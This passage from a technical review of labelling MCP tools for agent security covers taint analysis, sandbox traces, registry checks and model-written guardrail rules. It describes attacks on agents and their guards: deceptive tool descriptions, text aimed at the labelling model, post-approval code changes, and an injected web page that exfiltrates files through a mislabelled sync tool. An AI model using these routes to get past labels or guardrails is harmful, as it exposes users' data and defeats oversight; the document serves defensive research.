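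A checker can also miss bugs for reasons other than missing labels, so the number of missed bugs does not show how many labels are missing. A 2025 presentation at ICFP/SPLASH gave three causes of missed vulnerabilities: incomplete lists of sources and sinks, sanitizers that the checker does not recognise, and breaks in the path it follows. IRIS lost some paths because the program it was analysing wrote tainted data to a temporary file and read them back later. sync_workspace can create the same gap by saving a stranger's files to disk.

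DAInfer+ has separate scores for its labels and their usefulness, but the usefulness score makes the system look better than it is. Masoudian and colleagues also inferred pairs of functions in which one can return what the other stored. An earlier, prompt-based version of the system got about 80% of these pairs right. They gave a checker for Android apps only the inferred pairs that they had judged correct, and it found 310 flows of tainted data, compared with 225 without any pairs and 304 with a hand-written list. The test therefore measures the value of the list after someone has removed the mistakes, which a user with unfamiliar functions could not easily do.

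SemTaint has no score for individual labels. For 67 of the 106 vulnerabilities it found, the source or sink in the alert differed from the one in the reference data. Reviewers accepted these alerts because they still revealed the same vulnerability. That is reasonable for finding bugs, but it means the 65% figure doesn't measure the precision or recall of the labels.

### Whether the models already knew the answers

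Li, Dutta and Naik suggest that language models can label functions from so little information because their training data included popular libraries. This helps when checking programs that use those libraries, but it makes the scores a poor guide to unfamiliar tools. GPT-4's training data may include examples of how other programmers use a Java function, and perhaps even CodeQL's lists, which are public on GitHub. It would include neither for a private company's MCP tool.

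SemTaint has the same problem. Its test vulnerabilities came from security notices published by June 2021, years before GPT-5 existed, so the model's training data could have described them and their fixes. The four new vulnerabilities are better evidence because no public notice described them, but they were in popular packages that may still have appeared in the training data.

Familiarity does not guarantee correct labels, since gpt-4o-mini missed almost a quarter of the data movements in some of the best-known Java and Android libraries. How familiarity affects the other scores is unknown, because the published results for IRIS, DAInfer+ and SemTaint do not separate familiar functions from unfamiliar ones. An evaluator could test for this effect by replacing the names with neutral ones, or by using libraries written after the model's training ended. The second test would be fairer, because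 renaming also removes legitimate clues, such as the "send" in send_email.

Ordinary software also requires labeling unfamiliar functions. Across the projects in the IRIS benchmark, about 55% of the distinct source and sink labels applied to functions found in only one project, so a fixed list of popular functions would not have covered them.

### What changes when the labels protect an agent

The roles studied in this research only partly match those needed for labelling tools. In most of it, a sink is a dangerous operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and a source brings in text that an attacker could control. This is useful for labelling untrusted sources and side effects, but there is much less evidence on private data. All four vulnerability types in the IRIS benchmark concern untrusted input. In SemTaint's test, only 6 of the 162 vulnerabilities belonged to the two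 categories for exposing sensitive information, and the system found 3 of them. CodeQL's own method for detecting private data written to logs is fairly crude. As Chow, Schäfer and Pradel (2023) explain in *Beware of the Unexpected*, it uses hand-written patterns to guess from a variable's name whether the contents are sensitive.

Bug finding can also tolerate many more false alarms than an agent can. IRIS's 85% false alarm rate is too high, because it counts every alert as false unless the alert passes through the code that developers later repaired. When Li, Dutta and Naik read 50 alerts, they judged 27 to be plausible openings for an attack, which still leaves 46% false. A security engineer can work through such a list over several days and dismiss the false alerts, but for an agent, each one interrupts a task or requires another approval from the user.

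The difference is even greater for missing labels. If CodeQL's list lacks a sink, the checker misses a bug, but the program is no less safe than before, and a reviewer or another checker may still find the bug. When a sink is missing from an agent's declaration, the software can let private data through on every call, and the user may have given the agent more access because the defence seemed to be working. A recall of 87% is therefore a clear gain for a bug finder but a serious weakness in a defence that treats every unlabelled tool as harmless.

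An agent also has a language model between the source and the sink. A checker can often follow data through ordinary code and show that a particular value never reaches a particular operation, but it cannot follow data through a language model in this way. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker without a summary of how the model's output depends on its input must assume either that all the data pass through or that none do. Information flow control for agents usually assumes that all the data pass through, which leads to label creep. In a library, an unnecessary label on a function affects only the paths that pass through that function.

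## Labelling a tool from how it behaves when run

Running a tool can reveal behavior that its definition and code don't show, such as where an outside library sends its reports. A tester calls the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm, and a language model labels the tool from the resulting trace. Traces have improved models' labels in tests and have exposed network traffic missing from tool descriptions. But a trace covers only what the tool did on one occasion, so it can show that a tool needs a label but can rarely rule one out.

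### How a test run becomes a label

Before the run, the tester plants canaries, unique strings that are easy to recognise if they turn up elsewhere. Each label needs a different test.

| Label | What the tester does | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Records files and other state before and after the call | Something has changed |
| Sensitive source | Plants a fake password among the user's data | The password is in the tool's output |
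| Untrusted source | Puts a canary on a web page or in an email that an outsider could have written | The canary is in the tool's output |
| External sink | Puts a canary in the data the tool handles, and sets up a test server to receive it | The canary reaches the test server |

A test of sync_workspace might go like this:

1. The tester fills a workspace with files, one of which contains a fake password, and sets up a test server to act as the remote copy.
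2. The tester lists the files in the workspace and starts logging network traffic.
3. The tool runs with the test server's address in "remote" and with "prune" set to true.
4. The password arrives at the test server. The log also contains a connection to a company that collects usage statistics. The workspace has not changed, and the tool returns "12 files updated".
5. The model labels the tool an external sink. It does not label it a sensitive source, because the password was not in the output.

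The run shows where usage.report sends its data, which the code did not show. But the model misses the deletion, because the code uploads every file before checking for files missing from the remote copy. After a successful upload, there is nothing to delete. The tester would see a deletion only if the remote copy had rejected a file, perhaps for being too large.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, a system that automates much of this procedure. SandScope uses the schema to choose arguments. It puts a canary in a text field, the path of a planted file in a file-path field, and "true" in a yes-or-no option. For sync_workspace, it would put a meaningless string in "remote", and the upload would probably fail before the rest of the tool's code ran. SandScope then searches the output for canaries, including versions in a few simple encodings. On 30 test programs,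 it made 16 correct findings, missed 2 and raised no false alarms. The two programs it missed imitated malware contacting its controller and left no sign of this in the output.

A canary can appear in a tool's output even when the tool has leaked nothing. On one real server, a tool rejected an invalid argument and repeated it in the error message, which SandScope recorded as a flow from input to output. SandScope uses different canaries for arguments, files and environment variables, so a model reading the trace can distinguish this harmless echo from a leaked password.

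Monitoring the operating system can reveal actions that never appear in a tool's output. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, sent hostile inputs to servers while logging their commands, file use and network connections in the Linux kernel. This method flagged all 9 servers. Searching the code for risky patterns flagged only 2, but the search could read only Python, and the other 7 servers were in JavaScript. All 9 were deliberately vulnerable, so the test could not reveal false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having different flaws, so the monitor may have been detecting what any JavaScript server does when it starts.

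### What traces added in Contract2Tool

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) compared the labels that models infer from different kinds of evidence. They built 100 synthetic tools, mainly for calendars, email and documents, and wrote a gold "contract" for each. A contract lists what a tool needs before a call, what the call makes available, and whether the risk is low, medium or high. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event needs the event's identifier and is high-risk. Contracts let software show an agent only the tool it needs next. The contracts have no field for data roles, and their "effects" include both the information a tool returns and the changes it makes.

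The table gives averages across several models. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Risk labels correct | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| The above and the schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

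Extra text hardly improved the risk labels, and a third were still wrong when the model had the full documentation. Babu and Iyer point out that risk depends on the user's intentions, permissions and company policy, which a tool's documentation would not normally cover. They do not report risk accuracy for traces.

The models inferred effects less accurately as they received more text. For example, the documentation for a calendar search tool describes its output as a list of events, and several models recorded that as the effect. The gold contract instead lists an event identifier, because the agent needs one to update an event.

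Traces solved this problem. Each trace contains the state before and after the call, the tool, its arguments, its output and whether the call succeeded. After a calendar search, for example, the state contains an event identifier that wasn't there before, so the model can add it to the contract.

Babu and Iyer tested the contracts on the 283 steps in their reference solutions to 102 tasks. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the software offered the right next tool at 238 steps, or 84.1%. It offered a wrong tool at 23 steps and no tool at 22. With contracts from traces, it offered the right tool at every step. Agents using contracts from both documentation and traces completed 98% of the tasks. Agents completed 99% with the gold contracts and 78% when they saw all 100 tools.

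The perfect score probably overstates how well traces would work with real tools. Most of the traces came from successful reference runs, and the 283-step test also follows reference runs, so the models had probably already seen many of the transitions their contracts had to support. A company's real logs might not include the transitions an agent makes next.

The fixed vocabulary also made the task easier. The benchmark describes states with a set list of variables, and the gold contracts use the same list, so a trace shows the new event identifier in almost the same form as the correct answer. A trace from a real tool might contain a changed database file and some encrypted network traffic, which the model would have to interpret. The benchmark also mocks every tool's output, so no tool could make a hidden upload.

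The best set of contracts matched the gold contracts exactly for only 77% of tools. Its scores for preconditions and effects were 1.00 and 0.98, so many of the remaining errors were probably in the risk labels, which the 283-step test does not score. The experiment provides good evidence that traces help a model identify a tool's ordinary effects, but little evidence about whether they help with risk and no evidence about data roles.

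Models can also learn from runs when a tool's name is uninformative. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) disguised the names of functions and removed their documentation. One model tried the functions, and another wrote new documentation from the results. Across this and two other kinds of task, the method beat earlier ways of improving documentation by an average of 18.6%. However, the paper measured how well the models completed tasks, and a description can be good enough for that without mentioning a side effect such as uploading a file.

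### What MCP-SEC's live checks confirmed

Zhao and colleagues ran the 5,666 real tools that MCP-SEC had flagged as potentially risky from their text, trying to make each one perform the risky action. A program controlled the keyboard and mouse in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and typed one request for each suspected data role. Where possible, the researchers used canaries such as fake private files. A model classified the chat logs by whether the tool had brought in outside text, accessed private data or sent data out, and three people checked the results. The checking took 143 hours, or about a minute and a half per tool.

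The runs confirmed 1,062 of the 5,666 tools (19%). These included 487 untrusted sources, 406 sensitive sources and 190 external sinks, with 19 tools in more than one group. The model's precision at this stage was 95.1%, up from 85.5% when it had only text, and its recall was 98.8%. Checking whether a fake password is in a log is easier than judging whether a tool could return one. The reviewers again saw the model's reasoning before they decided, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

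The other 4,604 tools could still be risky. About 30% of the servers in the study needed access tokens for outside services, and signing up often required a credit card or a company account. Others needed a database, a desktop program or a Kubernetes cluster, and several did not run reliably even when set up correctly. The study counts a tool that never ran as unconfirmed, just like one that ran and did nothing risky. Some tools may have run with unsuitable arguments, or the agent's model may have refused to send the fake secret. Since the reviewers had accepted most text-based labels, misread descriptions can explain only a small part of the drop from 5,666 to 1,062.

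Some tools are also more likely than others to fail to run. A tool that requires an account often does so because it gives access to someone's email, files or money. The sensitive sources that most need a correct label may therefore be among the hardest to test.

Other testers had similar trouble. Of 91 popular repositories that Tan and colleagues tried to run, only 35 completed a basic session. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start, and 6 failed or timed out during a call. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to start 7,222 servers on their own machines. They started 86.3% of the Python servers and 72.7% of the Node (JavaScript) servers, but only 11.9% of the Rust servers.

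Even when a server runs, a test may not trigger the behaviour that matters. Tan and colleagues compared what the tools on 33 servers appeared able to do with what happened when they were run.

| | Signs of network use in the run | No signs of network use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions suggest network use | 5 servers | 14 servers |
| Tool definitions do not suggest it | 4 servers | 10 servers |

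A labeller using only the runs would have missed network use on as many as 14 servers, compared with 4 for a labeller using only the definitions. On one of those 4, a tool for desktop settings tried to connect to an outside host that its definition did not mention.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tool uploads a file in 1% of calls, at random. The chance of seeing at least one upload in 100 independent runs is

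1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a tool uploads data in 1% of calls, a tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an upload. If it does so in only 0.1% of calls, 100 runs have about a 10% chance of revealing one. After 100 runs without an upload, the tester can be 95% confident only that uploads happen in fewer than about 3% of calls. An agent that calls the tool 1,000 times could still trigger up to about 30 uploads.

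This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but 100 identical calls in the same sandbox may reveal no more than one. In sync_workspace, "prune" is false by default, so calls with default arguments would never reach the code that deletes files. Varying the arguments helps, but a tool with ten yes-or-no options has 1,024 combinations. Huang, Tang and colleagues found 150 cases in which a tool had access to files outside its intended scope. Six of these required a valid file in a particular format, such as a Word document. With any other input, the tool would have stopped before it reached the vulnerable code.

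Some behaviour depends on things the tester cannot easily vary. A tool might email a report on the first of each month, or copy data to a partner company only for business accounts. A tester who runs the tool on the 12th from a personal account will trigger neither, however often they repeat the test. Using an agent's ordinary logs does not solve this. Babu and Iyer note that such logs tend to contain common workflows and may omit rare behaviour.

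Testing tools one at a time can also miss effects that occur only when the tools are used together. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a server whose command tool rejects dangerous commands, such as the one for deleting files. An attacker can use the server's file-writing tool to put the forbidden command in a script, then have the command tool run the script. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 problems that involved several tools. None of the 19 effects occurred when they called only the last tool in each sequence. Testing every ordered pair of tools on a server with 20 tools would mean testing 380 pairs, and each pair may need several sets of arguments.

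### The hazards of running live tools

For a tool that deletes files, sends messages or spends money, the most informative test may also do real damage. SandScope avoids this by skipping tools whose names or descriptions suggest actions such as deleting, writing, updating or running something. This protects the tester but leaves the side effects of those tools untested. Choosing which tools to skip also relies on the same names and descriptions that the run was supposed to check.

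A tester can run a tool on throwaway files, test accounts and copies of databases. For an online service, this works only if the provider offers a test version or the tester can open a spare account. A mock service is safer and can show what the tool sends. But it responds only as its author programmed it to, so it can't show what the real service would do with it.

Repeating a failed call can also cause harm. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that goes through although the confirmation never arrives. The software tries again and pays the invoice twice. An automated tester that retries after an error could make the same mistake. The tester also cannot always undo a test. Cancelling a non-refundable flight does not recover the money, and a supplier may act on an offer before the sender withdraws it.

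Running an unfamiliar server also means running untrusted code. SandScope does not usually confine the servers it runs, so Tan and colleagues recommend running them in a container or a similar sandbox.

The risks are greater when the server belongs to someone else and has other users. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sent test attacks to 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Live tests can reveal settings missing from the published code, but a careless test could damage or expose other people's data. Zha and colleagues avoided this risk by testing only local copies.

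### What a local monitor cannot see

A tester can watch a server's files, commands and network connections when it runs on the tester's own machine, but sees only the arguments and the reply when it runs on someone else's. If a remote tool replies "Event deleted", that reply is the tester's only evidence that the event was deleted. Trofimov and Novikov therefore distinguish between what happened in the outside world and what the caller observed. If a payment tool times out, the caller may be unable to find out whether the payment happened unless the service offers a way to check.

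A local server that calls an online service is only slightly easier to monitor. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) intercepts and records web requests to outside services. The full request can be important because the destination alone may reveal little about the effect. Adam and colleagues point out that reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same domain. But even the full request, like the tool's code, does not show what the service does with the data it receives.

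A tester can check for some remote effects by other means. After calling send_email, the tester can look in the recipient's inbox. To find out whether a service shares its users' details, the tester can sign up with an email address used nowhere else and see who writes to it. But these checks find only effects the tester thought to look for, and a message to the unique address might not arrive for months.

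Traces from remote servers can also go out of date quickly. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared by the next, about three days later. Even if a server stays online, a trace is evidence only about the version that produced it.

### Combining code, configuration and runs

Code can reveal a deletion that no test happens to trigger, and a run can reveal a destination hidden in a library. The configuration adds information about where the tool will be used, such as which folder it should work in. MCP-FSD, the system that Huang, Tang and colleagues built, combines all three to find tools that return files from outside their intended scope. One of its examples is git_add, a tool in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that keeps track of changes to files. The tool adds files to the next saved version of a project. MCP-FSD examines it in three stages:

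1. A model reads the code and finds that git_add passes file paths to a library without checking that the files belong to the project.
2. A model drafts a boundary, which is a list of the files the tool should be able to read or change. It bases this on the launch settings, schema and description. The software extends the boundary if the code needs other files to work.
3. The tester plants fake credentials outside the boundary and makes three test runs. A malicious request without a sandbox should return the credentials. An ordinary request should work in a sandbox that enforces the boundary. The malicious request should fail in the same sandbox.

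The first run returned the credentials only after a second tool displayed the files that git_add had added. The developers have since fixed the flaw. MCP-FSD confirmed 150 cases that passed all three tests, and in 136 of them the planted text itself appeared in the reply.

The ordinary request can reveal that a declared boundary is too strict. One successful request does not prove the boundary is right, however, and Huang, Tang and colleagues have not measured how accurate the model's boundaries are. They looked mainly for private text in replies, so MCP-FSD can miss a tool that changes a file but doesn't report the change. In a separate case, they checked the files directly and found a tool writing outside its storage folder.

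A model can also use the code to decide which runs are worth making. In Zha and colleagues' system, a model reads the code, infers sources and sinks, and predicts an effect that a tester could observe, such as a new file or an outgoing request. Analysts tried to reproduce 150 of the predicted effects in a sandbox and succeeded with 124, or 83%. This measures precision but not recall, because the analysts did not search for effects that the model had failed to predict.

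Researchers at IBM Research also aim to produce labels for an agent's defences. Their method infers labels for information flow control from the agent's source code and libraries, and adds details from the deployment configuration. It then checks the labels by monitoring network traffic and files during a run. In the summary of their talk, they report that the combination improves accuracy but give no figures.

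Adam and colleagues restrict untested behaviour. A program that uses no language model analyses a tool's code and lists every kind of effect it could have. The developer then puts a small sandbox around each file or network operation, and the user's software sets limits for each call. For example, if the analysis finds that a tool can write files anywhere, the sandbox can restrict a particular call to the project folder. These limits would still apply to a rare behaviour that no test revealed.

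They tried this in three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and an unacceptable one. The combination allowed every acceptable version and blocked every unacceptable one. Code analysis alone also blocked the unacceptable versions, but it blocked an acceptable file write too because it could not determine in advance where the file would go. The prototype works only for servers written in Rust, and developers have to add the sandboxes themselves. For a remote server, the user also needs proof that it is running the analysed code.

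Adam and colleagues keep language models out of the code analysis so that its guarantees do not depend on a model's judgement. Their analysis identifies operations such as reading a file or contacting a network, but it does not determine whether the file is private or whether a stranger could have written the returned text. A person or a model would still have to supply those labels.

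## Tools whose authors want the wrong label

Most of the accuracy figures above come from tools whose authors had nothing to gain from a wrong label, but some authors would benefit from one. According to Anthropic's checklist for developers who submit tools to its directory, Claude can run a tool marked read-only without asking the user each time, but always asks before running one marked destructive. An author who wants to delete or steal a user's files would therefore prefer to mark the tool read-only.

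A labeller's average accuracy does not predict how often a dishonest author will get the wrong label. Suppose a labeller finds 98% of external sinks among honest tools. A dishonest author can privately run the same model on many versions of a definition and publish only one that gets the harmless label. If each version had an independent 2% chance of getting that label, 100 versions would give an 87% chance of at least one success. An author could do better by learning from the labeller's explanations. Everyone who uses the same model and prompt will probably get the same wrong label for the published tool.

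### What the MCP rule implies for a labelling model

The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), has a broader warning about "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". The broader wording matters for a labelling model because a tool's name, description and schema come from the same server as its annotations. If a model reads only these and answers "read-only", it is repeating the tool author's claim, and in FIDES's terms its label is as untrusted as the text it read.

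Tool authors usually have more reason to understate a tool's dangers than to exaggerate them, so a client can usually accept an untrusted server's warning that its tool deletes files. The client can therefore add restrictions fairly safely based on labels inferred from an untrusted server's text, but it should not remove any on that basis.

When developers first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation it cannot trust. The standard lets each client decide how much weight to give annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients trust a server once the user installs it. This gives little protection to a user who installs an unfamiliar server.

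A false annotation currently makes no difference in many applications, because they run every tool without asking the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits for building agents and found that 32 have no approval step by default. But the coding agent Codex CLI uses annotations to decide when to ask, and VS Code doesn't ask before running tools marked read-only.

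Yao and colleagues also paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool would run without any enforced approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user for approval before running any tool not annotated as safe. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools wrongly annotated as safe, even though Yao and colleagues assumed honest servers. A dishonest author could add a tool to that group by changing one value. Dishonest authors will have more to gain from doing this as more applications rely on annotations.

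### False descriptions

The simplest way to get a wrong label is to write a description that denies or omits the harmful effect. No experiment seems to have measured how often this fools a labelling model, but some evidence exists for models that choose tools. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues tested 66 real tools from two popular toolkits, LangChain and Llama-Index. For each one, their system generated a malicious tool whose description claimed a useful connection to the real tool, such as preparing its input. Agents could be led to call the malicious tool alongside at least 75% of the real ones. Of the real tools in that group, the malicious tools could collect data from 72% and corrupt information for 68%.

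The experiment shows that a model choosing tools often accepts the author's account of what a tool is for. The models were not asked to label the tools, so the experiment does not show which labels they would have assigned. Unlike a labeller, the agents also had a task to finish, which gave them a reason to pick a tool that looked helpful. In one example, the malicious tool did the job it advertised, but did it on the author's server, which received the user's search. A description can therefore hide an external sink without being false.

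The matching defence is to use evidence that the tool's author cannot freely shape. Source code partly qualifies, because its operations have to run, though the author can write anything in the comments and names. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to replace a tool's description with one generated from its code. The system removes all comments, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and filters out promotional words, then drops any claim that fails in a test run. Agents completed an average of 87.7% of 208 tasks with the new descriptions and 84.1% with the originals, so the new descriptions kept the information an agent needs to use a tool.

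Ye and colleagues also had a model attack the system by renaming functions and variables in copies of 12 tools. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered copy over the original between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate showed no upward trend, and with so few tools some of the variation was probably random. But a real attacker would keep the most successful version. The model also chose names that praised the tools instead of disguising what they did, so the result is weak evidence about labels.

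TRUSTDESC discards statements that a test run cannot check, because they matter less for using the tool. This is a weakness in a source of labels, because the discarded statements could include a true one that the tool secretly sends data to an outside address. Ye and colleagues also assume that the code contains no openly malicious behaviour, and they exclude remote tools, whose code they cannot inspect.

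Models can read code accurately when nobody is hiding anything in it. Yao and colleagues edited the annotations or confirmation code of 20 real tools, left 4 others unchanged and wrote 30 small servers of their own. Two models correctly identified whether and how each one asked for confirmation. Yao and colleagues do not report trying to disguise the edits. Test runs are also weaker evidence when a tool's author is dishonest, because the author can choose the conditions under which the harmful behaviour occurs.

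### Changes after approval

An author can also publish a harmless tool, wait until it is labeled as such, and then change it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a server notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. But the author's server sends this notification, and it covers changes to the list, not to the code behind the tools. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that a tool can also load its description from the author's server while the agent is running, so the text the model reads can change while the installed files stay the same.

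The defence is to fix the tool's version and relabel it whenever it changes. Docker's catalogue of MCP servers supports this for software that runs on the user's machine. Each package records the source code version it came from and carries a signature that the user can verify. This guarantee does not cover text or code that the program downloads later.

For a remote tool, a client can store a fingerprint of the definition and withdraw the label if the fingerprint changes. But sync_workspace could start sending a second copy of every file to its author without changing its definition. A monitoring service could miss this too. PolicyLayer, a company that publishes risk records for MCP servers, says it contacts remote servers every hour and rescans them if their tools appear to have changed. A dishonest author could have up to an hour before PolicyLayer notices a new definition, and PolicyLayer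 might never notice a change to the remote code alone.

If a model's answers vary between runs, relabelling also lets a tool's author keep publishing small updates until one gets the harmless label. A client can prevent this by applying stricter labels automatically and having a person approve looser ones. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a safety check for agents' tool calls, takes a similar approach to new tools. A model drafts annotations from the documentation, but they don't affect safety decisions until a curator approves them.

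### Text addressed to the labelling model

A description or code comment can also contain text meant to influence the model that assigns the labels. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the model reads some instructions in descriptions that human reviewers cannot see. A person who compares the label with the visible description may therefore find nothing wrong.

No published experiment appears to have measured how far such text shifts a model's tool labels. The closest evidence comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents. In one scenario, a model assessed a company's security while an attacker controlled one answer in the company's questionnaire. The attack counted as successful if the company's security score was at least 70. Out of 15 runs with each model, it succeeded in none with a Claude Opus model, none with GPT-5.4, and 7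 with a Gemini model. In another scenario, the attacker tried to get a model to rate a malicious email as safe, and succeeded in 1 of 15 runs with the Claude model, none with GPT-5.4, and 2 with the Gemini model.

These tasks resemble labelling because a model has to judge something from text written by someone with a stake in the judgement. The results suggest that some models resist such text much better than others. But the models were not asked to label tools, and 15 failed attempts in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 20%. A tool author who can test many versions in private needs only one that works.

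Other studies have tested whether a model or program can spot hostile text. In *Skill-Inject* (2026), models screened skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and recognised most of those with harmful additions. However, the additions targeted the agent that would later use the file, not the screening model. The pattern search by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard flagged all 491 samples from a benchmark of poisoned tools. Persuasive text cannot change how its fixed rules work, but the rules find only patterns that someone has listed.

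*Scan Before You Install* (2026) presents a skill scanner that combines both methods. Fixed checks look for known kinds of injected text, and the scanner's prompt tells its model to treat everything it reads as data. The paper acknowledges that neither measure shows the scanner can resist text designed to manipulate it.

A developer can limit the damage by giving the labeller no tools and rejecting any output that is not on a fixed list. In *COPEX* (2026), a guard model without tools checks each tool's schema and can answer only ALLOW or BLOCK. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model describes each proposed call using set attributes, and a fixed policy decides whether to allow it. These restrictions prevent hostile text from making the labeller send an email or write its own rule. But the list has to include "read-only", which may be the only label a dishonest tool author wants. MetaPermit's threat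 model also excludes dishonest tool authors, because it assumes that the attacker cannot change how tools are implemented.

If the labelling model reads all of a server's tools together, as MCP-SEC's did, text in one tool's description can affect the labels of the others. A separate prompt for each server keeps the useful context and prevents one server's text from changing another server's labels.

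### What registries and app directories check

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry do not promise to check tools' annotations. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They also verify that publishers own the names they use, but leave security scanning of the code to others. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, so a missing annotation is not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

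OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require explicit values for readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint on every tool. An automated review looks for annotation problems, and developers can appeal. The guidelines also ban hidden instructions and text that manipulates which tools the model selects. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* list annotations that do not seem to match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejection. In the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer attributed a rejection to a tool that was marked read-only but created a session on the company's server.

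After publication, OpenAI periodically compares each server's definitions with the approved ones. If a definition changes, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. But OpenAI stores only the definition, not the server's code, and calls always go to the live server. A developer who changes only the code does not need a new review if the published definition still applies. This lets developers fix bugs quickly, but a dishonest one could add an upload that the comparison would not detect.

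Anthropic also requires annotations. Its help page *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations, but this shows only that reviewers check whether annotations are present. Anthropic's checklist requires descriptions to match what tools do, and bans single tools that mix reading and writing through a general "method" argument. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test every tool only when a connector is considered for the higher "Verified" status, and tools run the same way under either label. Those tests could miss a hidden side effect in a tool that otherwise works correctly.

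Some companies want registries to compare annotations with code. Stacklok (2026), which runs a curated registry, checks that a package matches its published source. The company calls checking annotations against the code a "natural next step", but elsewhere in the same post says its registry has already verified them.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong label

A wrong label does less harm if the tool's access is limited. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends giving each server credentials only for what its tools need, separating reading from writing, and enforcing those limits somewhere the user controls. Its example is GitHub's system for agent workflows, which runs its MCP server in read-only mode and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. If a tool on that server were falsely labelled read-only, the server's credentials would still not let it write. AgentBound's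 container likewise enforces its limits regardless of the tool's description.

Containment cannot remove access that the tool needs for its advertised job. A container can restrict get_forecast to one weather service, but if the tool's author runs that service, the author still receives anything the agent enters as the city. The client could accept only names from a list of cities, which would make it hard to send a stolen password through that field. A list would not work for send_email, because an email has to allow arbitrary text.

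## Letting a model write the guardrail rules

A label restricts an agent only when a rule in the guardrail policy uses it. Several systems now have a language model write these rules, which gives the model more influence over the agent's limits than labelling alone and creates new ways for those limits to fail.

### Facts, rules and judgements

A model can state facts about tools, write rules that use those facts, or judge each call as it happens. For send_email, stating a fact means labelling the tool an external sink. A rule might be "if the agent has read outside text, ask the user before calling an external sink". Judging a call means deciding whether the agent may send a particular email, based on the email, its recipient and the conversation so far.

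Developers can divide these jobs in different ways. In Yan's proxy, a model provides the facts, users write the rules and ordinary code applies them. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents checks each proposed call against the user's intent and plain-language rules, which is closer to judging.

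A misjudged call is a single mistake, although an attacker can repeat whatever worked. A bad rule affects every call it covers, but a careful reader can find it in the policy. A wrong fact about a tool affects every rule that uses it and can't be found by reading the rules. According to a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explicit rules need accurate conditions as well as faithful wording, and controls on data movement need accurate labels.

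### A wrong fact behind a correct rule

Suppose a policy contains this rule:

```
ask_user(call) if outside_text_read and external_sink(call.tool)
```

An attacker's web page contains instructions for the agent to email the user's files to a stranger. The agent calls send_email. The declaration marks that tool as an external sink, so the software asks the user for approval, and the user refuses.

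The attacker then rewrites the page to make the agent call sync_workspace with the attacker's address in "remote". The labeller had interpreted "sync" as downloading, so the declaration does not mark sync_workspace as an external sink. The rule's condition is therefore false, and the software uploads the files without asking. The log shows an ordinary permitted call, because the software correctly applied a sensible rule to a wrong declaration.

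Formal checking would not reveal the mistake. A solver is a program that searches every combination of facts for one that breaks a requirement. It can confirm that the rule works correctly whether external_sink is true or false, but it cannot determine which value is right for sync_workspace. ActGov, a system whose rules a model drafts and a solver checks, has a similar rule against outward calls that the user's task did not authorise. The rule depends on a tag marking the tool as sending data outward, and ActGov assumes that the tool specifications are trustworthy. Other ActGov rules might still stop the upload, because they limit each task to certain tools and check where a target address came from. They also need facts, such as which arguments count as targets.

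Yan simulated how correct rules perform when they rely on wrong facts. Each rule banned one type of action, such as deleting or sending, and should have stopped every tool of that type. With the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. When the proxy sent low-confidence cases to the user, the share of banned tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, but needless interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

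Labels for ambiguous tools also varied between runs. Yan labelled 10 difficult tools ten times each, and 5 of them did not get the same action label every time. Two users with the same "never" rule could therefore get different protection against the same tool.

### How three systems generate rules

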